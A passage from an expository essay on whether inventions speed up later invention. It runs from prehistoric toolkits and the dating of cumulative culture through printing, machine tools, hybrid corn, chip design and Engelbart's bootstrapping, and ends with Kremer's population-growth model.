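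The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed, arguing in 2006 that the Tasmanian toolkit was adequate for how people lived there. Some of the missing mainland tools may never have reached the island, if people on the mainland invented or adopted them after the land bridge disappeared. The Tasmanians may also have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed the things they made with them.

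In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues made a more general attack, arguing that Henrich's model links population size to skill only under implausible conditions. The most important is that learners copy the best person available, whereas children in small societies learn a great deal from their parents. If every child copies a parent of average skill, the ln *N* term drops out of the model's equation, and a population of a million does no better than one of a hundred. They added that the evidence also conflicts with the model. Among hunter-gatherers, the riskiness of the environment has often predicted the toolkit better than population size has.

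Henrich and eight co-authors replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the effect also appears in models with more realistic learning, such as those in which children learn first from their parents and then improve by watching someone better. They also objected that the tests on hunter-gatherers count only the members of an ethnic group, although people trade with, marry and learn from outsiders. Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded and replied again.

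Other tests have also given mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found the same pattern in their tools for getting food. Collard also co-wrote the critique, and both results could hold if population size matters for farmers and islanders but much less for mobile foragers. But none of these correlations shows whether larger populations or better tools came first. Better tools feed more people, so a correlation would appear even if population size had no effect on invention.

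Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the group size. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) used a computer game in which groups of 2 to 16 people passed on designs for a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs, though a laboratory session is much shorter than the thousands of years in the Tasmanian case.

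The answer also depends on how population and complexity are defined. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that a community in which many people copy one person can act like a much smaller one. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures complexity by how tightly the parts of a technique depend on one another. By that measure, striking a flake involved six nested levels of action in the late Acheulean, the age of hand-axes, compared with four in the earlier Oldowan. Population size also has a much weaker effect in the models when complexity is measured this way.

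If the critics are right, one route of the feedback loop was weak for most of prehistory, but the loop could still have worked through better teaching and combination. The Tasmanian case is also evidence against inferring mental ability from tools alone, whichever side is right about its cause. Roughly ten thousand years of separation produced a very large difference in technology between peoples with the same mental abilities.

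### Three million years of toolmaking

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmakers began to depend on inherited knowledge. They counted the distinct steps in toolmaking sequences and compared the counts with a baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture. The baseline came from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments with people who had never knapped stone, and random flaking. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results by period.

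| Years ago | Steps per toolmaking sequence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Far above it at the upper end |

The maximum sequence length rose by one step in the first 2.7 million years and by eleven in the last 600,000. This looks like a long period of very slow growth followed by rapid growth. Simple techniques survived, since the shortest sequences in the last period still have only five steps. The maximum also tends to rise when archaeologists have more sites to sample, so it probably exaggerates the change somewhat. A change 600,000 years ago still fits other evidence. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points to late Acheulean tools and stone-tipped spears, which modern learners find hard to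 master just by watching.

Hominins seem to have kept making stone tools throughout the long quiet period, without losing the ability and having to start again. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest such a loss. This doesn't prove that hominins taught toolmaking continuously. People with no training can work out Oldowan toolmaking sequences, so hominins may have kept reinventing them. If so, there was little cumulative culture for a feedback loop to amplify.

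Some techniques also seem to have appeared early and then failed to last or spread. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) mentions barbed bone points from 800,000 years ago. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) dates each technique from when it becomes a consistent part of the record, which puts barbed points at 95,000 years ago. Toolmakers in southern Africa were preparing stone cores in a planned way about 900,000 years ago, long before the related Levallois method became established. Some early finds may be misdated or misread. But if they are sound, hominins could invent techniques long before they could reliably retain them, as we would expect in a population that forgets innovations about as fast as it makes them.

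The change around 600,000 years ago could still have had a biological cause. According to Key, hominin brain size increased both within species and from one species to the next, and both the size and the organisation of the brain changed in the second half of the Middle Pleistocene (about 780,000 to 130,000 years ago). The rise in tool complexity coincided with these changes, and we cannot tell from the tools alone which drove the other.

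### The brains of modern humans

Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz scanned the insides of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls for *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018). They found that brain size was already within the range of people living today by 300,000 years ago. Most of the inventions that archaeologists associate with modern humans came much later, so growth in brain size cannot have been their immediate cause.

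Brain shape is less conclusive. Modern brains are rounder than those of earlier humans. Neubauer and colleagues found intermediate forms, which an earlier review, *Functional craniology and brain evolution*, had treated as unknown. In their sample, the shape changed gradually and reached the present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, as modern behaviour appeared. They took this as a sign of genetic changes that affected early brain development.

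A gradual change of this kind is compatible with the feedback account, in which raw innovative ability may rise slowly and push a population past a threshold. It does not support the idea of a sudden mutation. It may not even reflect a change in the brain, because Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues (2022) found that children of early *Homo sapiens* already had braincases of modern shape and that only the adults differed. The researchers attributed this difference to larger faces.

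### A late revolution or a slow assembly

The archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued that human behavior changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, when a genetic change improved the brain. In his account, people who looked modern had behaved much like their predecessors until then, but now began to make art, ornaments and elaborate bone tools, and spread out of Africa. Kolodny and colleagues point out that such a change amounts to a jump in *P*<sub>lucky</sub> in their model.

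In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that Klein's revolution was an illusion caused by too much attention to Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought a finished package with them. They found that blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance trade appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. These appeared at different times and in widely separated places, as though people had assembled the package piece by piece.

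After 25 more years of excavation, Colagè and d'Errico's dataset allows a rough check. It gives dates for 103 innovations, from stone hammers to number symbols. Apart from seven that they place at the very start of the record, the innovations fall into the following periods.

| Years ago | Innovations established | Rate per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 2 million | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
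| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Since 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

The rate rose about a hundredfold, despite a drop between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. The biggest recent increase came around 100,000 years ago, and the rates before and after 50,000 years ago were almost equal. This pattern fits McBrearty and Brooks's account much better than Klein's.

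The innovations in the last two rows are bunched, though. Twelve, including bows and arrows, date from between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, only one from the next 10,000 years, and nineteen from between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. So there was a burst at about the time Klein proposed, but there was also an earlier one, and people had already established about three quarters of the innovations in the dataset by 50,000 years ago. Seven of the nineteen are varieties of painting, engraving and carving that Colagè and d'Errico list separately, but that another archaeologist might have counted as one or two innovations.

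They admit that the history of their discipline influenced which innovations they chose, and that a list drawn up twenty years earlier would have looked very different. The dates are robust to small errors, but the counts depend on how finely one divides the innovations. The table is good evidence that there was no single revolution, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

### Better teaching as part of the loop

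Colagè and d'Errico built the dataset to study teaching. For each innovation, they and a group of specialists judged the simplest way of passing it on that would keep it from being lost. A learner might only need to watch from a distance, or might need slowed-down demonstrations, explanations, or a sequence of separate lessons. They found that newer innovations generally required more elaborate teaching. Their evidence suggests that people could explain things openly by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language.

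They describe this as co-evolution, with new techniques and new ways of teaching each promoting the other. It would be a natural form of the second kind of game-changer, which reduces forgetting. They also note that a population can change how it learns and teaches without genetic change.

But the evidence for better teaching comes from the techniques themselves. If specialists infer careful teaching from the difficulty of a tool, the two will always appear together. The study can therefore show that inherited knowledge became harder to pass on, but not that teaching improved first, which would have to be true for better teaching to be a cause of the acceleration.

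### What would separate the explanations

Genetic change, population growth, climate and gaps in preservation could each explain a burst of innovation in the archaeological record without any feedback from earlier innovations. The shape of the record can't distinguish between these explanations, since Kolodny and colleagues' model produced both steps and smooth curves with the same settings. The order and location of the changes are more informative.

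| Explanation | What should precede a burst | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from earlier innovations | Techniques that later ones use, or better ways of teaching | New techniques that owe nothing to earlier ones |
| Genetic change | The spread of a gene variant that affects the brain | The same burst in people without the variant |
| Population growth or contact | Denser settlement, or exchange over longer distances | Bursts in small, isolated groups |
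| Climate | A large shift in local conditions | Similar shifts with no burst |
| Gaps in preservation | No real change, only better survival of remains | The same burst in materials that always survive |

Preservation is the easiest explanation to examine. Wood, hide and plant fibre rot, so an old invention may look recent. Colagè and d'Errico scored every innovation for how well it survives, how continuously it appears, how many examples exist and how easily archaeologists can recognise it. Together the four scores explained about 3% of the variation in dates, no more than chance would produce. Paige and Perreault's evidence also suggests that preservation is not the explanation, because it comes from stone, which survives from every period.

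The dataset for this test cannot include innovations that left no trace, which are probably most common in the oldest periods. Colagè and d'Errico themselves cite work on present-day African foragers, who have rich symbolic lives but leave little that would last. Poor preservation probably makes the early periods look emptier than they were, but a great many early innovations would have to be missing to account for a hundredfold rise.

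Klein's late mutation is hard to reconcile with how early human populations separated. Carina Schlebusch and colleagues (2017) used ancient DNA from southern Africa to estimate that the ancestors of today's Khoe-San peoples separated from other humans between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago. All living peoples have the full range of human abilities, so either those abilities are older than the split or a later variant reached everyone through interbreeding. A very useful variant could have spread this way, but it would have had to spread quickly and to almost everyone. João Zilhão and colleagues (2010) reported pigments and perforated shells from Neanderthal sites in Spain, which are a further difficulty because the Neanderthal lineage had separated long before any of these dates.

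Slow genetic change is much harder to rule out, and it may not be a competing explanation. Key describes loops in which tools improved the diet, a better diet supported a larger brain, and a larger brain made better tools possible. In such a loop, a genetic change might come just before a burst of innovation and still be the result of earlier innovations. The brain can also change without genetic change. Key cites an experiment in which learning to make Stone Age tools altered the connections in adults' brains.

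Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) used genetic estimates of past population sizes to show that Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic was about as densely populated as Africa had been some 100,000 years ago, when similar behaviour first appeared there. If this behaviour depended on population density, that would explain why it emerged at different times in different places, which a single mutation explains poorly. Population growth could itself be part of a feedback loop, because something had to make the larger populations possible, and better tools are one candidate.

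Climate is a more plausible outside cause. Martin Ziegler and colleagues (2013) matched bursts of innovation in southern Africa with rapid changes in climate, and wetter conditions there could also have supported more people. But the climate had changed many times in the previous two million years without any comparable result. It may have determined when a burst happened among people who already had enough techniques to build on. Slow changes can also have sudden effects. In the model in *Epistasis between cultural traits causes paradigm shifts in cultural evolution*, customs that depend on one another stay the same for a long time while the environment steadily changes, then all shift together.

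The feedback explanation predicts that bursts should consist largely of things that earlier inventions made possible. Attaching stone to a handle is a good case. Colagè and d'Errico date simple handles to 500,000 years ago, tools with several attached parts to 200,000, glue to 180,000, and bows and arrows to 65,000. The order fits the prediction, and each invention does seem to help with the next. The pace is a problem, because in *Evolution in leaps* a toolkit usually fills up soon after the leap that began it, and here the first follow-up took 300,000 years. Either the later steps were large leaps themselves, or people invented them many times and lost them.

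More ancient DNA would be the most useful new evidence. If people before and after a burst of innovation had the same variants of the genes that shape the brain, researchers could rule out genetic change as the cause of that burst. According to Key's review, almost no DNA of this age survives from Africa, where most of the earlier innovations appeared.

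## Inventions that made inventing easier

Archaeologists rarely know what a prehistoric toolmaker had learned from others, but for more recent inventions, historians often know who built on whose work and can sometimes estimate how much the earlier work helped. Three questions make the cases comparable: whether the invention raised the rate of later innovation, whether later innovations improved the same means of inventing, creating a feedback loop, and how large and fast the effect was.

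The second question matters because a research tool that never improves gives one lasting gain but no sustained acceleration. In Jones's equation with φ = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 1% a year when a new tool doubles every researcher's output. Growth jumps to 2%, then slows, as it does whenever φ is below 1. After 100 years growth is back to 1%, compared with 0.67% without the tool, and the stock is four times its original size instead of 2.25 times. But if the tool itself gets 0.6% better whenever the stock of ideas grows by 1%, φ effectively rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and growth accelerates because φ is now above 1.

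### Writing and printing

Officials in Mesopotamia began to write shortly before 3000 BC, mainly to keep accounts. Writing helps people invent, and later inventions improved writing. Alphabets replaced hundreds of signs with two or three dozen, paper replaced costlier materials, and printing made copies cheap. But these improvements took centuries or longer to arrive, and it is hard to tell how much they owed to written knowledge. Nobody has a good estimate of writing's effect on invention, because the societies that adopted it were also developing cities, taxes and specialised trades.

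Johannes Gutenberg set up his printing press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Economists had found no evidence that printing had affected national productivity or income, but *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) looked at cities instead, 205 of which had a press by 1500. It used population as a sign of prosperity because few records of city incomes survive and towns with good wages drew migrants. Cities with early presses had previously grown no faster than otherwise similar cities, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew 60% faster.

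Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of a press. The metal alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. They spread outwards from Mainz, so distance from it affected a city's chance of getting a press. Distance had no clear relationship with growth in the century before. Using only the differences in adoption that distance explained, Dittmar estimated that an early press made a city nearly 80% larger by 1600 than it would have been without one, but the 95% range runs from about 1% larger to about three times as large. A simpler regression gave about 21%. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no significant effect, which suggests that Mainz mattered because of printing.

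Almost all of the gain went to ports. Dittmar attributes this to printed arithmetic books and merchants' manuals, which taught people to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. These skills were most valuable where there was long-distance trade. He thinks printing probably did less to spread industrial techniques, because those travelled with skilled workers. His study therefore shows that printing helped cities grow, but gives only indirect evidence that it helped people invent.

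Printing also did little to improve printing itself, and its effect looks like a single large step. The technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. The price of English books stayed at about a third of its level before Gutenberg, while the price of Dutch books fell further, to about a sixth. The first known printed instructions for making type appeared only in 1540. After 1600, the growth advantage of cities with presses is too small to distinguish from zero in the full sample, although it lasted in ports.

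East Asia is the strongest evidence that cheap books are not enough to start an industrial revolution. Chinese printers were using carved woodblocks by the ninth century, Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans were printing with metal type before Gutenberg was born. Printed books also covered technical subjects. In 1313 the Chinese official Wang Zhen published a treatise on farming and its machinery that described his own wooden movable type. Yet no industrial revolution followed for centuries. Movable type was less useful for a script with thousands of characters, but woodblocks also made books cheap. Printing may still have made China more inventive than it would otherwise have been. In Europe, too, some 300 years passed between Gutenberg and the cotton mills.

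### Science and craft

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks the important change in eighteenth-century Europe was that people who studied nature and people who made things began exchanging more knowledge, which he calls the Industrial Enlightenment. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do something. People can use a technique without understanding why it works, but they can then improve it only by trial and error, and the improvements soon run out. If they understand it, they can better judge which changes are worth trying. Techniques also help science by supplying instruments and puzzles. Encyclopaedias and learned societies sustained this exchange by making it easier to find out what others already knew.

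The steam engine led to a science that helped produce a better engine, but the process took nearly two centuries. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, long before anyone had a good theory of heat. In 1824 Sadi Carnot tried to work out the maximum efficiency of such engines, and thermodynamics grew out of his analysis. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel used thermodynamics to design a better kind of engine.

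Inventors also needed workers who could build their designs. Mokyr argues that Britain had the best engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights in the world on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and credits apprenticeship. Meisenzahl and Mokyr add that these workers could routinely make accurate parts and fill in whatever an inventor's instructions left out. A shortage of such workers would have limited how many working machines a country could build, even if it had plenty of science.

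The account explains why improvement might continue where earlier bursts had died out. It explains the first textile machines less well, because several of them needed no science. Nobody has measured how much science sped up invention.

### Howes's habit of improvement

In the 1730s John Kay invented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. The historian Anton Howes, quoted in Capitalism Magazine's *Howes*, likes this example because the invention took only some extra wood and string. People had been weaving for five thousand years and could have invented it at any time in that period.

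Howes concludes that the idea of improving things had been missing. In *Is innovation in human nature*, he argues that people pick up this idea, which he calls the improving mentality, from others, and that those who don't innovate have often never considered it. He studied 677 people who innovated in Britain between 1651 and 1851. *Innovators working together* (van Dulken, 2016) reports that at least 83% of them shared innovation instead of keeping it to themselves. In *Capitalism's Cradle*, Howes sums up their creed as improving things and passing the habit on. He also told the Works in Progress podcast that everyone already looked to Britain for innovation by 1700, well before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution.

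The idea that innovation spreads from person to person is a rival to explanations that rely on better tools or better science, but it also describes a feedback loop. The number of innovators grows exponentially if each one inspires, on average, more than one other person to innovate, and the habit dies out if the average is below one. A small change, such as livelier coffee houses or cheaper post, could push the average above one and start a rapid rise. The rise would end once most people who could pick up the habit had done so, so this loop on its own gives a single large increase in innovation.

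A sample made up only of innovators cannot show that people who met innovators were more likely to become innovators, because many others may have met them and invented nothing. Howes says he can't explain why Britain was unique by looking at Britain alone. Van Dulken suggests that the patent system may account for some of the sharing, though he thinks the system was weak at the time. Some inventions also had to wait for a tool. James Watt had the improving mentality and thought of his improved steam engine in 1765, but for about ten years nobody could make him a cylinder that was round enough.

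### Machines that make machines

The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved Watt's problem with a boring machine he had developed for cannon. In *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, Carlsson (1983) writes that Watt's engine would probably have failed without it. Steam engines then gave ironmasters more power, which made iron more plentiful. Engineers began to build machines from iron instead of wood, which required machine tools (powered machines that cut or shape metal), and better machine tools made better engines.

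A tool can produce something more accurate than itself. For example, in 1840 the engineer Joseph Whitworth described a way to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. A worker rubs two plates together, scrapes off the high spots and repeats this until they fit. The two plates could still be curved, with one bulging into the hollow of the other, so the worker makes three plates and fits every pair. Two bulging plates can't fit each other and neither can two hollow ones, so all three pairs fit only if all three plates are flat. The plates can then guide the moving parts of a machine tool that cuts straighter than earlier ones.

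*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) gave the best-known account of how such improvements spread. According to the summary in *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009), manufacturers at first built their own machines, but specialist firms took over when demand grew. These firms could serve very different industries because almost all metalwork uses the same few operations, such as drilling, milling and grinding. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. When a toolmaker solved a problem for one customer, the solution was soon available to the others.

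American factories provide many examples. The milling machine and the turret lathe developed largely in gun factories, and sewing-machine makers then adopted them. The first Columbia bicycles were made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1878. Bicycles needed ball bearings with hardened steel balls that were perfectly round and identical in size, which only better grinding machines could make. Lathes designed for bicycle hubs also worked well for locomotive parts. Car makers later needed systems that forced oil through moving parts, and machine-tool builders put the same systems into their own machines.

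Patents give a rough idea of the size of the effect in Britain. Based on MacLeod and Nuvolari's figures, mechanical engineering patents rose from about 85 in the 1780s to about 1,320 in the 1840s, nearly sixteenfold, while all other patents rose about eightfold. Mechanical engineering accounted for almost 30% of patents with about 3% of manufacturing workers, which MacLeod and Nuvolari find remarkable, though much of that 30% came from people in other industries. For example, lace manufacturers and other users of lace machines took out 81% of the patents on those machines. Machine users usually made the radical inventions in their own trades, and machine makers refined and spread them.

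People carried much of this knowledge with them. MacLeod and Nuvolari traced which engineers had worked for which, and found that Henry Maudslay's London workshop produced more founders of leading firms than any other. This fits a feedback loop through skills and tools, but it also fits Howes's view that people become innovators through contact with other innovators.

Karl Marx thought that growth would become irreversibly self-sustaining once machines made machines, which he dated to about 1850. According to Carlsson, most types of machine tools changed only in small steps between 1850 and 1914, becoming faster and more accurate but keeping their basic forms. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, describes the American data for this period as a formidable problem, so nobody knows the exact pace.

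Machine tools are used to make better machine tools, but each improvement seems to help only modestly with the next. Duke and Brand (1981) found that output per hour in the American machine-tool industry rose by 1.1% a year from 1958 to 1980, compared with 2.8% in manufacturing as a whole. Over those 22 years, productivity grew 27% in machine tools and 84% in manufacturing. Some of the shortfall came from weak demand and from firms keeping skilled workers during slumps, and output per hour may miss improvements in what the tools could do. Still, if this feedback were strong, the industry's productivity should have grown faster than that of manufacturing as a whole.

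### Methods of inventing

Some inventions are methods for producing further inventions. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the nineteenth century's greatest invention was the method of invention. Economists associate the idea with Zvi Griliches's work on maize.

To make hybrid corn, breeders fertilise plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line breeds true. These inbred lines are weak, but a cross between two of them can be very vigorous. At first hybrid seed was too expensive, because the weak plants had to produce it. In 1918 Donald Jones proposed crossing two hybrids, so that vigorous plants produced the seed that farmers bought.

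Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, called hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating". No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to apply the method afresh in each region. Parts of Iowa and Illinois were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. Farmers who switched got yields about 15 to 20% higher. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to adoption in each area, and the curves levelled off at different heights. Almost all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid by 1959, but the share settled at 30 to 60% on the dry western plains because the seed didn't pay for itself on poor land.

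Hybrid breeding gave corn a steady supply of improvements, but no acceleration. Griliches later named the rising yield of hybrids relative to older varieties as one reason they spread. Breeders could cross good lines to get better parents for the next round. This improved their material but did little for their method. Average American corn yields have risen by roughly two bushels per acre a year since the 1950s, with help from fertiliser and denser planting. Two bushels were about 5% of the yield then and are little more than 1% now.

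Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* disputes even the size of the first gain. Once money went into hybrids, researchers in effect abandoned every other kind of corn breeding, so nobody knows how good the older varieties could have become. Seed companies also had reason to favour hybrids, because farmers who replant hybrid seed get a poorer crop and so must buy new seed each year. The 15 to 20% gain is a fair measure of what farmers gained by switching, but it probably overstates what the method added to plant breeding.

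*The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) finds the same pattern in the new crop varieties that spread through developing countries. *Grilichesian Breakthroughs* (Darby and Zucker) adds recombinant DNA, which lets biologists move genes between organisms, and scanning probe microscopes, which can image single atoms. It reports enormous growth in nanotechnology papers and patents, though this doesn't show that the microscopes improved microscope design. Biologists did use recombinant DNA to improve recombinant DNA work at least once, by mass-producing the enzymes that cut and copy DNA.

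### The research laboratory

The organised research laboratory is a method of inventing that applies to almost anything. German dye companies began employing teams of chemists in the 1870s, Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876, and by the 1920s large American firms such as General Electric and AT&T had their own. Inventing became a salaried job in which people shared equipment, could consult specialists in the same building, and worked on projects that could continue after the person who started them left.

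Laboratories have produced many inventions, but they have also employed many people. Showing that they raised innovative ability would require knowing whether the same chemist invents more in a laboratory than outside one, and no good historical estimate exists. Nelson (1959) gives a reason for caution, observing that private inventors and small workshops still produced many of the most significant inventions. He attributed this to uncertainty, since a large laboratory is good at pursuing a plan, but nobody can plan an invention whose value is not yet apparent.

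Laboratories invent equipment for laboratories. Bell Labs produced the transistor in 1947, and two physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory built the first scanning probe microscope in 1981. Improvements in how laboratories are run are harder to find. A modern industrial laboratory has far better instruments than Edison's did, but it is not obviously far better managed.

### Computers that design computer chips

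In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, Bresnahan (2019) applied Rosenberg's analysis of machine tools to computing, where the main customer is sometimes another technologist. Chip design is the clearest case, because chip designers use computers to make the parts of better computers.

In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the layout of the 4004, an early microprocessor with about 2,300 transistors, by hand. During the 1970s engineers began to simulate circuits on computers before building them. In the 1980s they got software that could turn a description of what a circuit should do into a detailed design. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Drawing them all by hand, at one per second without stopping, would take a person about 2,500 years.

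So the loop is closed, and modern chips could not exist without it. Yet the number of transistors doubled at a fairly even pace, about once every two years, growing by a factor of about 35 million (25 doublings) in 51 years. Self-sustaining acceleration would have shortened the intervals between doublings, but there is no sign of that, and the industry needed ever more research to keep the doublings coming.

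One reason may be that better computers bring harder design problems. If a chip has twice as many transistors, engineers have at least twice as much to lay out and check, so a computer that is twice as fast only keeps the design time from growing. Faster computers also don't speed up the other steps. Firms still have to build factories and develop machines that print finer patterns, and a wafer of chips spends months in production no matter how quickly engineers designed them. Nobody seems to have measured how much slower progress would have been if the design software had stopped improving in, say, 1990, so the strength of this loop is unknown.

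### Engelbart's programme

Most of these feedback loops arose without anyone intending them, but Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to create one deliberately. He laid out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), before he had built anything. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and that person's tools, language and working methods, and a better computer was only one part of it.

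Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three kinds. A-work is its ordinary business, such as making cars. B-work improves how it does A-work, for example by redesigning the assembly line. C-work improves how it does B-work, perhaps by finding a quicker way to test new assembly lines. Engelbart thought organisations neglected C-work, though it could speed up everything else. His own team was to go first, using its tools to build better ones, which he called bootstrapping. For instance, the team wrote its own programming language and used its system to write and edit the system's own programs.

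In 1968 Engelbart gave a 90-minute public demonstration that included the mouse, linked documents and two people editing the same text from different places. The system was decades ahead of ordinary computing, but the team's lead did not keep growing. In the 1970s several members left for Xerox's new research centre, funding ran out, and the institute sold the system. The mouse and linked documents later became widespread, but few organisations took up C-work, the work of improving how they improve, as Engelbart meant it.

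Engelbart's team used a mouse and a keyset, which had five keys that the user pressed in combinations with one hand. Anyone can learn to use a mouse in a minute, but the keyset took practice, and according to *Douglas Carl Engelbart* it never became as popular. A team that co-operates closely can train its members to use difficult tools, but other people mostly adopt what helps them on the first day. Engelbart needed people to change along with their tools, but the tools were much easier to spread.

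The team's improvements may also have sped up too little of the work. If handling documents takes a fifth of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous raises output by only a quarter. Engelbart never published a measure of how much faster his team was getting, so neither he nor his sponsors could tell whether the bootstrapping was working. One small project losing its funding doesn't show that the idea was wrong. Programmers everywhere now use software to write better software, much as his team did, though not as part of any programme.

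### Closed loops and single steps

The cases differ in whether people can use the results of an invention to improve that same invention.

| Means of inventing | Did the loop close? | Effect over time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Yes, very slowly | Unmeasured, with centuries or more between improvements |
| Printing | Hardly at all between 1500 and 1800 | One large step |
| Science and craft together | Yes | Unmeasured, and slow at first |
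| Habit of improvement | Yes, if Howes is right, until most people have it | One large rise, unmeasured |
| Machine tools | Yes | Steady improvement, with slow productivity growth by 1958–80 |
| Hybrid corn | Partly, through better parent plants | Similar gains in yield each year |
| Research laboratory | For equipment, less clearly for organisation | Unmeasured |
| Computer-aided chip design | Yes, most directly | A doubling about every two years |
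| Engelbart's programme | Yes, within one team for some years | Lasting inventions, but no lasting acceleration |

Even where an invention clearly helped people improve it further, no single case shows a growth rate that kept rising through its own feedback. In chip design, the most direct case, progress was exponential at best, even with a growing research effort.

The individual steps may still add up. Cheap books helped people learn mathematics, mathematics helped engineers, engineers built machine tools, and computer chips could not exist without precise machines. If each step makes the next one arrive sooner, the whole sequence can accelerate even though no single step does. Studying inventions one at a time would miss this, but researchers can look for it in the output of whole economies over many centuries.

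## Population, ideas and the long record of growth

For most of history nobody recorded what economies produced, so economists who study growth over thousands of years usually look at population instead. They can do this because, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798, better technology in a poor farming society eventually increases the population rather than the average income. A better plough, for example, raises incomes for a while, but more children then survive, and the population grows on the same land until the average person is about as poor as before.

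A larger population may also improve technology faster, because it has more potential inventors and everyone can use what any one of them finds. Every farm in the world can use the same plough design, even though each needs its own plough. Better technology then feeds more people, who improve technology faster still.

### Growth in proportion to population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived what this loop implies in a few lines. Let *A* be the level of technology and *p* the population. Land is fixed, so output is *Ap*<sup>α</sup>, with α below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore *Ap*<sup>α−1</sup>. Suppose population always adjusts until income per person is at the level *ȳ* that keeps numbers steady. Then

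$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\dot{A}}{A}$$

Land's share of output is 1 − α, and Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of it. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Now suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Putting this into the equation above gives

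$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250. All the doublings, however many there are, fit within 2,000 years.

The second assumption amounts to φ = 1 in Jones's equation, a value with little support. But even if old technology neither helps nor hinders new inventions (φ = 0), population growth still rises with population, roughly as its two-thirds power. Kremer also looked for values that would match both the long acceleration and the steady growth of modern rich countries, and arrived at φ = 0.4, with 1% more people producing 1.2% more improvements.

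With these values, technology that was 1% better supported 3% more people, who produced 3.6% more improvements. The better technology also helped inventors directly, adding another 0.4%. The total elasticity is therefore 4, far above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, and nine-tenths of it came from the larger population.

### Testing the loop on world population

Kremer compared population with its later growth rate over 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The fitted line put growth near zero at zero population, as the model requires. The table uses the 0.52 figure to estimate growth at some of his dates.

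| Date | Population | Growth per year from the 0.52 rule | Growth per year in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.0004% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
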